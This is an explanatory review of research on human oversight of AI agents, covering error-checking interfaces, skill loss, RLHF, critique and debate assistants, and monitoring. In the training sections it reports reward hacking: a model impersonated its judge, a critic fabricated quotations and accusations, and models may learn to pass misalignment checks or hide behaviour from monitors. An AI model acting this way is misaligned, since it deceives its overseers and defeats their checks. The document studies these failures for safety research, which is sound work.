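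*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) notes that researchers have proposed several checking interfaces, including warnings and displays of a model's reasoning, and have often found improvements in error detection, speed or user ratings. But studies of designs that failed may be less likely to be published.

### What the successful designs share

Zhou and colleagues' formats and VibeTrace both organize a long record of steps so that people can follow it more easily. All three of Zhou and colleagues' formats also keep the original problem next to the solution, summarize the numbers given in the problem, and use the same color for a quantity wherever it appears. A student can then compare each step with the problem instead of searching back through a block of text.

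The explanations in Bansal and colleagues' main experiments instead gave people reasons for the AI's answer, which also made wrong answers more convincing. Microsoft's new interface combined the two approaches. Its links and lists of requirements helped people find evidence, but its check marks also gave them a conclusion. This may explain why people became faster and more confident without catching more errors. Nobody has tested this directly, though a trial could compare the same interface with and without the check marks.

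Whether people catch an error probably also depends on whether the interface shows the information they need to find it. In the mathematics experiment, everything a student needed was on the screen. In the aquarium example, the correct answer depended on a price that the agent had never found, and in the billing task, people had to think of a test that nobody had run. A clearer record of an agent's actions does not necessarily show what the agent left out. A list of the agent's assumptions and unchecked requirements could help, but only if whoever writes it thinks of the right ones.

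### How far small samples and short tasks limit the conclusions

Microsoft's third study was too small to rule out a useful improvement in catching errors. Participants caught 13 of 24 errors in each condition, so the true rates could plausibly differ by as much as 28 percentage points in either direction. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an increase from 55 to 70 percent in the share of errors caught, a trial would need about 160 wrong answers per interface. If each person saw two wrong answers per interface, that would take about 80 participants instead of 12.

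The study's other results are also uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval for the effect on the time taken to catch errors runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so the new interface may not have saved any time. The interval for the increase in confidence when people missed an error runs from 0.01 to 1.88, which barely excludes zero. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because they were calculated as if several judgments by the same person were independent. The result is a good reason to measure confidence in future trials, but it is weak evidence that such interfaces generally cause false confidence.

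The participants in these experiments also had more reason to look for errors than most people do at work. Half the answers in Microsoft's third study were wrong, as were nine in ten of the mathematics solutions. People who use a reliable agent all day see far fewer errors, and Claude Code's users approve nearly all of its permission prompts. People at work may catch a smaller share of errors than the experiments suggest. But they also know their own projects better than they would know an experiment's tasks, and they have more to lose from a mistake. One participant in *Looks Fine to Me* said the tasks felt low-stakes and so didn't seem to need much effort.

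Short sessions cannot show how people use an interface after months of practice. Several participants in Microsoft's third study found the new interface hard to learn, and they might have caught more errors once they knew it well. They might also have got used to the check marks and stopped examining the work they marked.

The mathematics solutions had between four and seven steps, while current agents can work for hours and leave records too long for anyone to read in full. A display that helps a student find one wrong step in seven may not help an engineer find one among thousands. But longer records could also make a good display more valuable, because the engineer can't realistically check the work without one. To find out which effect is stronger, researchers would have to plant rare errors in agent work that takes hours to produce and have people review it with different interfaces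 over several weeks.

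## Do people keep understanding and control when agents do the work?

Experiments on catching errors mostly test people who already know how to do the work they are checking. If agents do that work for years, people will get less practice at it and may become worse at checking it, even with a good interface.

### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. The operators of an automated plant still have to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that automation takes away what they need to do both.

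Skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has only watched an automated plant for years may run it like a beginner. The operator also has to take over when something has gone wrong and the job is harder than usual. People who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who only watches lacks that feel when an alarm sounds. Even motivated people cannot concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

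Bainbridge also pointed out that the first people to supervise automated plants had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. Mitchell and colleagues raise the same concern about AI agents, whose users may never develop the basic skills they would need to step in.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practice on a simulator. Clearer displays might not be enough, because people remember information better when they have had to think about its meaning, and they may learn little from a display they can read without effort. Bainbridge's final irony was that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to act.

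Programmers have an advantage over plant operators, who may have only seconds to respond. A programmer can usually leave an agent's change unmerged and study it for an hour, and Bainbridge thought people could be impressive problem solvers when they weren't under time pressure. But some defects in code give no sign, whereas a failing plant usually sets off an alarm. Programmers therefore depend heavily on their knowledge of the particular program and of programming in general. Researchers have begun to measure how agents affect people's knowledge of a particular program, but they have little evidence about how agents affect programming skill over months or years.

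### The same model behind two interfaces

*(Im)Paired Programming* randomly assigned 54 computer science students to one of two AI tools for building a browser game, a variant of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. One tool was an agent that edited the student's files and let the student accept or reject the changes. The other was a chatbot that could not see the student's code and gave only short, generic examples, so the student had to write the program. Both tools used OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

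The students who used the agent finished sooner and met more of the game's requirements. All the students then answered up to 12 questions about their own code, seeing only the parts included in each question.

| Question | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of two equivalent pieces of code is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
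| What would happen if this piece changed? | 74% | 75% |

Agent users averaged about 67 percent across the four types of question, and chatbot users 84 percent. The largest gap is the least important for oversight, because a reviewer rarely needs to remember which of two equivalent versions is in the program. The gap in knowing what a piece of code is for matters more, since a person who doesn't know its purpose can't judge whether it works. The two groups were equally good at predicting the effect of a change, though the researchers suspect those questions were too easy.

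Next, every student had 20 minutes to add features to their game using only the chatbot. The two groups did about equally well, apparently because two effects canceled out. On a scale from 0 to 1, the researchers estimated the effect of having used the agent as

0.177 (better starting code) − 0.204 (weaker understanding) + 0.065 (everything else) = 0.038

The total is close to zero, with a confidence interval from −0.163 to 0.239. The breakdown is less certain than the comparison between the groups, because the researchers randomly assigned the tools but not the students' levels of understanding.

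The experiment is rare evidence about the interface, because a difference in models cannot explain the result. But the tools differed in several ways, including what the model could see, what it would answer and whether it could edit files. These are all part of the interface in the wide sense, and the experiment cannot separate their effects. The simplest explanation is that people understand code better when they write it themselves. An ordinary chatbot that wrote whole functions might have left students with less understanding than this deliberately limited one.

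How students reviewed the agent's work may also have affected how much they understood. The seven who accepted some changes file by file averaged 78 percent on the questions, while the six who sometimes accepted changes just by sending another prompt averaged 62 percent. However, the file-by-file reviewers had also done better on a programming quiz beforehand, and they still scored below the chatbot group's average. Students recognized that they understood less with the agent but still preferred it.

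### Finding faults in generated code

Weaker understanding matters for oversight if it makes people miss errors. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) tested this with 35 people, including students, academic staff and professional developers. Each person wrote one small program alone and another with an AI chat tool. The researchers then planted faults in both programs, such as a minus sign in place of a plus, and asked the person to find them.

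On average, people found 11 percent more faults in the code they had written themselves than in the generated code. They also finished searching their own code 20 percent faster. Memory may explain part of this difference. Someone who typed a plus sign may notice that it has become a minus, but an agent's own mistakes are there from the start, so the reviewer has no correct version to remember. People who relied heavily on the chat tool and engaged little with the task showed significantly weaker understanding.

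Other experiments have had mixed results. Oertel and colleagues cite one by Shen and Tamkin, in which 52 developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those who had AI help did worse on a later quiz, especially if they had let the AI write the code. But in another experiment, with 21 people, AI made no major difference to understanding. These results suggest that people can use AI without losing much understanding, but often lose some when they let it do most of the work.

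### How developers oversee agents at work

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Twelve worked at the same large technology company as the researchers. The developers oversaw agents in four ways: they set limits and wrote standing instructions, planned tasks with the agent, watched it work, and reviewed the result. They rarely watched agents work, perhaps because they gave them small, quick tasks. Many put effort into planning to have less to review and repair later.

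When they did review, they relied on four rules of thumb:

- If the agent's plan looks good, the agent probably followed it.
- If the tests pass, the code is correct.
- A quick look will reveal most problems.
- It is reasonable to trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects.

These rules save time, but an agent can depart from its plan, and tests can miss a requirement, as the silent-defect experiments showed. Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects is the riskiest rule, because people then check least where they are least able to notice an error. One developer released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, having reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit." Another had trouble changing a font size because they had not written the code and had to work out how it was organized.

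A larger survey suggests that such shortcuts are common. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) questioned 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. Sixty-nine percent agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the agents' output. Half said they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

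Many developers who closely reviewed their agent's code still approved some of its actions without a close look. Among the 105 who closely reviewed most or all of the code, 61 percent often did this for at least one type of action, such as running destructive commands or reading files that contain passwords. Among other developers it was 67 percent, which is too close to establish a difference. An action can delete data or expose a secret without leaving a trace in the finished code, and only 20 percent of all respondents kept or checked a log of what their agents did.

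Knowing about the dangers did not seem to help either. Seventy percent of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users could have both heard about more problems and approved more actions. These are self-reports, and a quick approval may be sensible for a routine action. Still, warnings alone may not make people check more carefully.

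### An agent that learns when to ask

*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents. Thirteen were concerned about subtle bugs that pass review, and 12 about losing their own understanding of the code. But the respondents did not want constant interruptions. Eleven preferred the agent to check in at important milestones, and two only when something risky or unexpected happened.

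Hedwig is a coding agent that tries to meet these wishes by varying how much it does without asking. A developer can set firm rules, such as never changing certain files, and the software enforces them whatever the language model proposes. For other actions, a small statistical model estimates how safe it is to go ahead. The method is logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a score between 0 and 1:

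score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b₁₃x₁₃

The *x* values are 13 features of the proposed action, such as the size of the change, how much other code it could affect, and how often the developer has refused similar actions. The *b* values are weights, which Hedwig adjusts after each decision the developer makes. In a demonstration, Hedwig went ahead silently if the score was above 0.90. Between 0.20 and 0.90 it went ahead but marked the action for later inspection, and below 0.20 it stopped to ask. Hedwig asks less often about a file if the developer keeps approving changes to it, and more often if they refuse several. The developer can also withdraw trust from one part of the project without resetting the rest.

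Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig with simulated developers on 11 changes. For a cautious developer, Hedwig stopped at all four changes that another AI model judged to need approval, and at two that did not. Claude Code, given the cautious developer's preferences as written instructions, stopped at only two of the four. For a permissive developer who needed no interruptions, Hedwig still stopped four times. No people took part in the test, so it does not show whether Hedwig helps anyone catch errors.

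The main risk is that Hedwig could treat habitual approval as trust. In the test, it inferred that a developer wanted fewer interruptions if they had approved at least 90 percent of actions. Claude Code's users approve more than 90 percent of permission prompts, perhaps partly out of habit, so the average user would pass that threshold. Hedwig also records how carefully developers review changes, which might help it distinguish trust from inattention, but nobody has tested whether it can.

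### Who makes the decisions?

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model attributed the decisions in each session to the person or to Claude. People made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only about 20 percent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write.

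These shares give every decision equal weight, but an execution decision can change the result. Suppose a programmer tells an agent to round invoices to the nearest cent but doesn't say when to round, so the agent decides. For an invoice with three items at $0.334 each, the customer pays $0.99 if the agent rounds each item before adding them, and $1.00 if it adds them first.

People who knew more about the task also had more success directing Claude. A session counted as a verified success only if there was firm evidence, such as passing tests. People whom the model rated as novices reached verified success in 15 percent of sessions, compared with 28 to 33 percent for those rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, the rate was 15 percent for experts and 4 percent for novices. The rating itself may explain part of this link, because the model treated correcting Claude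 as a sign of expertise.

The expertise that mattered could come from outside programming. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for people in other jobs. An accountant who knows exactly which rules a program must follow can direct an agent well without knowing the programming language. But the study excluded sessions that ran without a person taking part, where people presumably make fewer of the decisions.

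Anthropic's staff gave agents a lot of work but seldom left it unchecked. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, and they said they used Claude in about 60 percent of their work. More than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20 percent of their work. Respondents may have interpreted "fully delegate" in different ways, and the models have improved a lot since then. Even in the six months before the survey, the average length of the longest run of actions Claude took without human input in a session rose from about 10 to 21, while the average number of human messages fell from 6.2 to 4.1.

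### Has control moved up, or is knowledge being lost?

This evidence may mean that people have kept control but now exercise it over goals instead of code. The developers in Wu and colleagues' survey most often intervened because an agent had misunderstood the task (65 percent), and only 34 percent did so because it was about to run a risky command. Some Anthropic employees compared the change to earlier moves toward programming languages that handle details such as computer memory automatically. Most programmers no longer understand those details well, but software development has continued.

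The comparison has a weakness. Programmers can ignore the details because the software that translates their code is very reliable and follows precise rules. An instruction in English leaves more to interpretation, and an agent may fill the gaps differently each time, so somebody still needs to be able to check how it filled them.

People may instead be losing the knowledge they need to correct agents. Anthropic calls this the "paradox of supervision" because using Claude well requires supervising it, which requires coding skills that may fade with heavy use. Some Anthropic engineers sometimes work without AI to maintain their skills, much as Bainbridge suggested for plant operators. Others doubted that fading skills would matter, because they could either relearn them or would never need them again.

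Both readings may be partly right. In interactive sessions, people still make most of the decisions about goals, but experiments suggest they often understand less of the resulting code. So a person can choose the right goal and fail to notice that the agent has missed it. But understanding one program less well after one session doesn't show that people are losing their general ability to program or review code.

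### What would settle the question

A long trial could distinguish between the two readings. Researchers could give several hundred developers the same agent and model for a year. Half would let the agent write all their code, while the other half would write code by hand one day a week. Every three months, both groups would review unfamiliar agent-written changes containing planted faults. Some would break a stated goal, such as leaving refunds off a bill. Others, such as a security hole, would be visible only in the code.

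If control has only moved to a higher level, both groups should remain equally good at catching broken goals. The group that always uses the agent might miss more of the faults hidden in the code, but automated checks should catch most of those. If people are losing knowledge they need, that group should get steadily worse at catching both broken goals and hidden faults, including faults that the automated checks miss.

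The trial should report results separately for people who learned to program before agents became common and for those who learned afterward. Experienced developers might do well for years on skills they already have, as Bainbridge's first generation of operators did. A result based only on them could make oversight look safer than it will be when newcomers take their place.

Anthropic suggests watching whether expertise still makes sessions more successful. If experts' advantage shrinks, models may be starting to supply the judgment that people now bring. But a session can count as a verified success if the code passes its tests, even if it contains a defect the tests miss. The advantage could therefore also shrink because experts had stopped catching errors that novices miss. To tell which had happened, researchers would have to count the faults that appeared after the code was released.

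## What happens when judgments made with AI help are used to train models?

A programmer who rejects an agent's faulty change protects one project, but the agent is just as likely to make the same mistake again. AI companies also collect people's judgments to train models, so an interface that improves those judgments can change what the models later produce.

### From a person's choice to a changed model

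The best-known way to train on people's judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps.

1. **People compare outputs.** A person sees two or more answers to the same request and picks the better one. Companies hire people to do this, and they also ask ordinary users to choose between two answers, as *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes.
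2. **A second model learns their preferences.** This reward model gives each answer a score, and training adjusts the scores until they predict people's choices.
3. **The first model trains to score well.** It writes many answers, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely.

In the second step, the usual formula is

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

When two answers have equal scores, people choose each one half the time. If they choose answer A 60 percent of the time, its score is about 0.41 higher than the other's.

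The third step can turn a small bias in people's judgments into a large fault in the model. Suppose a model is equally likely to give a correct answer or a polished wrong one, and people prefer the wrong one 60 percent of the time. Companies usually limit how far training can move a model from its original behavior. If β is the strength of that limit, ideal training gives

odds of a wrong answer after training = odds before × e^(score advantage of the wrong answer / β)

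With β = 0.1, training raises the odds of the wrong answer from even to about 58 to 1, so the model gives it 98 percent of the time. If a better interface cuts the share of people who prefer the wrong answer to 40 percent, the same training produces a model that gives it only 2 percent of the time.

If these people had only been checking finished work, the interface would have cut missed errors from 60 to 40 percent. But an interface that cut the share of people who prefer the wrong answer from 80 to 60 percent would barely change the trained model, because they would still be the majority. Real training doesn't follow the majority this exactly, but it tends to magnify whatever people consistently favor.

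In the successful case, both the oversight and the model have improved, which is why people disagree about whether this is safety work.

### Critique assistants

One way to improve the judgments is to give people a critique assistant. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models at OpenAI to summarize some aspect of a text and to criticize such summaries. In one example, a summary described a story as set in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should have mentioned that the setting was a video game.

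People who saw the critiques found about 50 percent more flaws than people who did not. The researchers also had some people write deliberately misleading summaries, and reviewers who saw critiques of these found the intended flaws 50 percent more often.

Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticize, but also wrote more helpful critiques of their own answers. They found no clear sign that models' ability to explain flaws was catching up with their ability to detect them. A model could therefore give an answer it can recognize as flawed and fail to tell the person what is wrong. Larger models could also use the critiques to improve their own answers without a person, so the same work advanced capabilities directly.

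Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) introduced CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained with RLHF to critique code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, described each one, and then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Because they knew where the bugs were, they could tell a useful critique from one that merely sounded convincing.

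CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors with a median of five years' experience in the programming language, who spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. But it also raised more false alarms, including bugs that did not exist. Contractors who worked with CriticGPT wrote more complete critiques than contractors working alone, but not more complete than CriticGPT's own. They reported fewer nonexistent problems than CriticGPT alone, so their main contribution was to remove false alarms.

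OpenAI also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique and substantially lowered the rating in 24 percent of cases. Second reviewers without critiques did so in 6 percent. The comparison probably overstates the critic's benefit, because reviewers with critiques saw only answers in which the critic had reported a problem, and some critiques may have been persuasive but wrong. Still, it suggests that OpenAI had been rewarding ChatGPT for flawed answers.

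McAleese and colleagues did not test whether better judgments led to a better model, because running the whole training process with and without the critic would have been too expensive. They assumed that better judgments would improve the model, but warned that a critic could remove some human biases and introduce new ones. Training would magnify a new bias if it affected every judgment in the same direction.

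### Do critiques and debates help people judge?

Debate goes further than a single critique by having two AI models argue for opposite answers before a person decides which is right. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to expose.

The strongest recent result in its favor is in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran five experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific topics, and arranged for about half to start with a mistaken belief. In the main debate experiment, people picked the correct statement from a pair 41.3 percent of the time before reading a debate and 57.6 percent afterward. When a single AI adviser argued for one statement, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent.

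These percentages correspond to 38 and then 53 correct answers from 92 people, so the final score is not clearly better than guessing. Including people who read a debate before discussing it in a group raises the final score to about 61 percent, which is harder to attribute to luck. In this larger sample, three-quarters of the people who were at least 85 percent confident were right. A company could train only on judgments made with that much confidence, but it would have to discard more than 70 percent of the data.

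*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found that debate helped people more than a single adviser did, this time on disputed claims about COVID-19. The benefit was largest for people who already held mainstream beliefs. If that pattern holds generally, debate may help least where people's errors are most consistent.

Showing people evidence without a verdict may work better than a debate or an adviser. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI checker was right on 87.7 percent of 1,918 sentences, compared with 80.6 percent for a majority vote of people. But on the 280 sentences where the checker was least confident, people were right on 71.3 percent and the checker on 60.5 percent.

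Having people judge only those 280 sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent. Showing them the checker's search results and quotations raised it to 91.3 percent. This evidence helped individual raters when the checker's verdict was right and did not hurt them when it was wrong. Adding the checker's reasoning and verdict made people rely on the checker too much. Adding a short debate neither helped nor hurt.

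As people practiced, their unaided accuracy on the full set rose from 75.1 to 82.7 percent, and the evidence stopped making a significant difference. Also showing them the checker's verdict and confidence now made them less accurate than giving them no help. A company that tested an assistant once and kept using it could end up with worse training data.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest negative result. In the first study, 192 people answered questions with help from a version of GPT-4 that was right 75 percent of the time. Half first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. In the second study, people researched the model's answers online, some with guidance from the model. The guidance gave no overall advantage, and both groups became more confident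 in the model's answers even when those answers were wrong.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed an earlier experiment in which people with an AI assistant had outperformed both people alone and AI alone. They concluded that the assisted people probably did better partly because they had knowledge the model lacked. That advantage shrinks as models learn more.

The first study may be less discouraging for training than it looks. Accepting a wrong answer teaches the model to give more like it, while occasionally rejecting a good one mostly slows learning. An assistant that helped people catch errors could therefore improve a model without raising their overall accuracy, as long as they did not consistently reject one kind of good answer.

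### Does better judging produce a better model?

Some of the best evidence on this comes from studies with AI judges, which are cheap enough to make the thousands of judgments that training needs. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a critic helps a weaker model judge a stronger model's answers to coding and logic problems. In three of five pairings, the critic reduced the rate at which the judge accepted wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points.

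In those pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's objections without checking them. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, using the judgments of a weaker Gemini model. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. In one version the judge saw only the model's solution, and in the other it also saw a critique. The same model wrote both the solution and the critique, and training rewarded it for the critique when the judge rejected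 the solution.

Without the critic, the model learned to fool the judge. By 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of its solutions included text impersonating the judge or a critic. Its score kept rising while its accuracy fell. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent instead of 72.6 and then stayed near its peak. Training on the correct answers, which would not exist for the problems where oversight matters most, reached 77.3 percent. The critic therefore closed

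(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 45 percent

of the gap. Preventing the later decline is the more important benefit, because a company without correct answers could not tell when to stop training.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early tests it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, until the researchers limited them to 150 words. With a still weaker judge, it made up quotations and falsely accused the solver of mistakes. The training depended on the word limit, which is an interface decision because it governs what the judge sees. But the limit also prevented the critic from fully explaining subtle errors.

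This is direct evidence that helping a judge can change the model trained on its judgments. It is only indirect evidence about people, who may be harder to fool with a fake verdict but easier to wear out or flatter. Mathematics also has definite answers, and a critic may more easily mislead a judge on questions of value.

### Is this safety work?

Supporters of this research argue that better feedback stops models from learning to produce answers that flawed judges wrongly approve. Critics argue that better feedback makes AI more useful, which attracts investment and speeds up the development of stronger models.

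Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF at OpenAI, defended the early work on it in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that the simplest plausible way to align AI is for people, perhaps with AI help, to evaluate what a model does and train it to do what they rate highly. He said that more ambitious methods such as debate use the same techniques, so researchers needed to build the simple version first. He also thought they could learn more by studying its real failures than by predicting them.

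Christiano argued that developing RLHF did little harm because it mattered little to companies' profits at the time, others would have developed it anyway, and avoiding it would have led people to underestimate AI until progress caught up abruptly. In a footnote added much later, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days.

The forum member habryka objected that ChatGPT, released two months before Christiano's post, owed most of its success to RLHF. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities research as $10 billion of extra investment. Christiano replied that training on good example conversations would have worked about as well. He thought it mattered more that ChatGPT was built for conversation and easy to use, and that people had not noticed how much models had improved.

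Another participant gave most of the credit to the free, convenient chat window. But one who had tried talking with an earlier model found ChatGPT much better at conversation, so the window was probably not the whole explanation. If Christiano was right, the interface did more to speed up AI investment than the training method did.

Christiano and habryka disagreed less about the numbers than about the principle. In the replies to Christiano's post, habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 to $500 billion, so an extra $10 billion would be an increase of 2 to 5 percent. Christiano was willing to accept that, and estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. But habryka thought the extra money would go more directly toward advanced AI than most investment does, and that ChatGPT might also have intensified the race between companies.

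One critic argued that Christiano's work on RLHF had no net effect if others would have developed it anyway, and did harm by advancing capabilities if they would not have. But having a safety method sooner is valuable even if others would have developed it later, and the claim of harm assumes that the harm from any advance in capabilities outweighs the safety benefit, which is the point in dispute.

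Assessing each risk separately may be more useful. More accurate feedback reduces the risk that people will reward the wrong behavior and so train AI to pursue the wrong goals. It also makes AI easier to sell, which could lead sooner to misuse, arms races between developers, or models capable of deceiving the people who train them. The case for funding the research is therefore stronger for a funder who worries most about bad feedback than for one who worries most about a race.

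Christiano wanted RLHF research to address important failures, such as a model that "knows" something but does not tell its users, and he did not count every improvement to RLHF as safety work. The same standard could apply to critique assistants. If markets already deal well with harms that customers notice, as Nielsen argues, finding obvious errors mainly improves the product, and an assistant does more for safety by finding wrong answers that look right.

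### Google DeepMind's plan

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's plan for AI that may surpass people at most tasks. They expect supervision to become harder as the gap in ability grows, so they do not want to rely on people alone. Their first line of defense is amplified oversight, in which AI helps people judge other AI. Developers train models on these judgments and work out which situations people need to judge for the models to behave well in new ones too.

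The second line of defense assumes that the first may fail. Developers restrict what the model can access and monitor what it does, as they would with an untrusted employee. Shah and colleagues warn that it may be unwise to use this monitoring as a training signal, because the model could learn to hide bad behavior instead of stopping it.

### When a check becomes a target

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* explains this drawback with a calculation. Suppose developers train 100 models, of which only 10 are aligned, and use a test that passes 90 percent of the aligned models and 10 percent of the misaligned ones.

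| | Aligned models that pass | Misaligned models that pass | Share of passing models that are aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test used only after training | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| Models trained to pass the test | 10 | 90 | 10% |

The second row is for the worst case, in which a misaligned model can learn to pass without becoming aligned. In that case, the developers learn nothing from a pass.

Keeping the test out of training means developers have to train more models. Only 18 of the 100 models pass, so developers would have to train between five and six on average to get one that does. The method also fails if almost no models are aligned. If only 1 in 100 were aligned, and aligned models were just twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passed would have only a 2 percent chance of being aligned. Developers who keep adjusting their methods until a model passes are also gradually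 training on the test.

A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that developers should use some checks in training and hold others back. Ordinary training already rewards many things related to good behavior, so developers cannot keep every useful check out of it. They have to decide which checks they most need as independent evidence.

OpenAI separates the two uses in its successor to CriticGPT, which reviews changes to whole software projects. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that a checker used in training should catch as many errors as possible, even if it raises many false alarms. A reviewer that people use must raise few, or they will stop reading it. Its comments should therefore have the highest possible value of

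P(correct) × time saved − time to check − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a correct warning saves 60 minutes, checking any warning takes 10, and a false alarm wastes another 20. Showing a warning with a 60 percent chance of being correct saves 18 minutes on average. Showing one with a 20 percent chance loses 14, so the reviewer should not show it, though it could still be useful in training.

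Trębacz and colleagues also watch for signs that OpenAI's coding model is learning to evade the reviewer, which uses the same underlying model. Programmers changed their code after 46 percent of the reviewer's comments on AI-written changes and 53 percent of its comments on human-written ones. OpenAI takes these rates as a sign that the reviewer remains similarly effective on both, but the figures don't account for errors the reviewer never mentioned.

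A company can also accidentally train its models on a signal it meant to use only for monitoring them. OpenAI monitors the reasoning its models write before they answer, and discovered that it had accidentally graded some of that reasoning during training. It concluded that this probably did not substantially affect its ability to monitor the models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* says that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80 percent of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

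The same thing could happen with an ordinary review screen. The approvals and corrections people make on it are convenient training data, and a company that uses them may get a model that makes fewer mistakes. But the model will also have learned what people approve on that screen, including the mistakes they overlook. To find those mistakes, the company would need a second way of checking the work, and it would have to keep the results of that check out of training.
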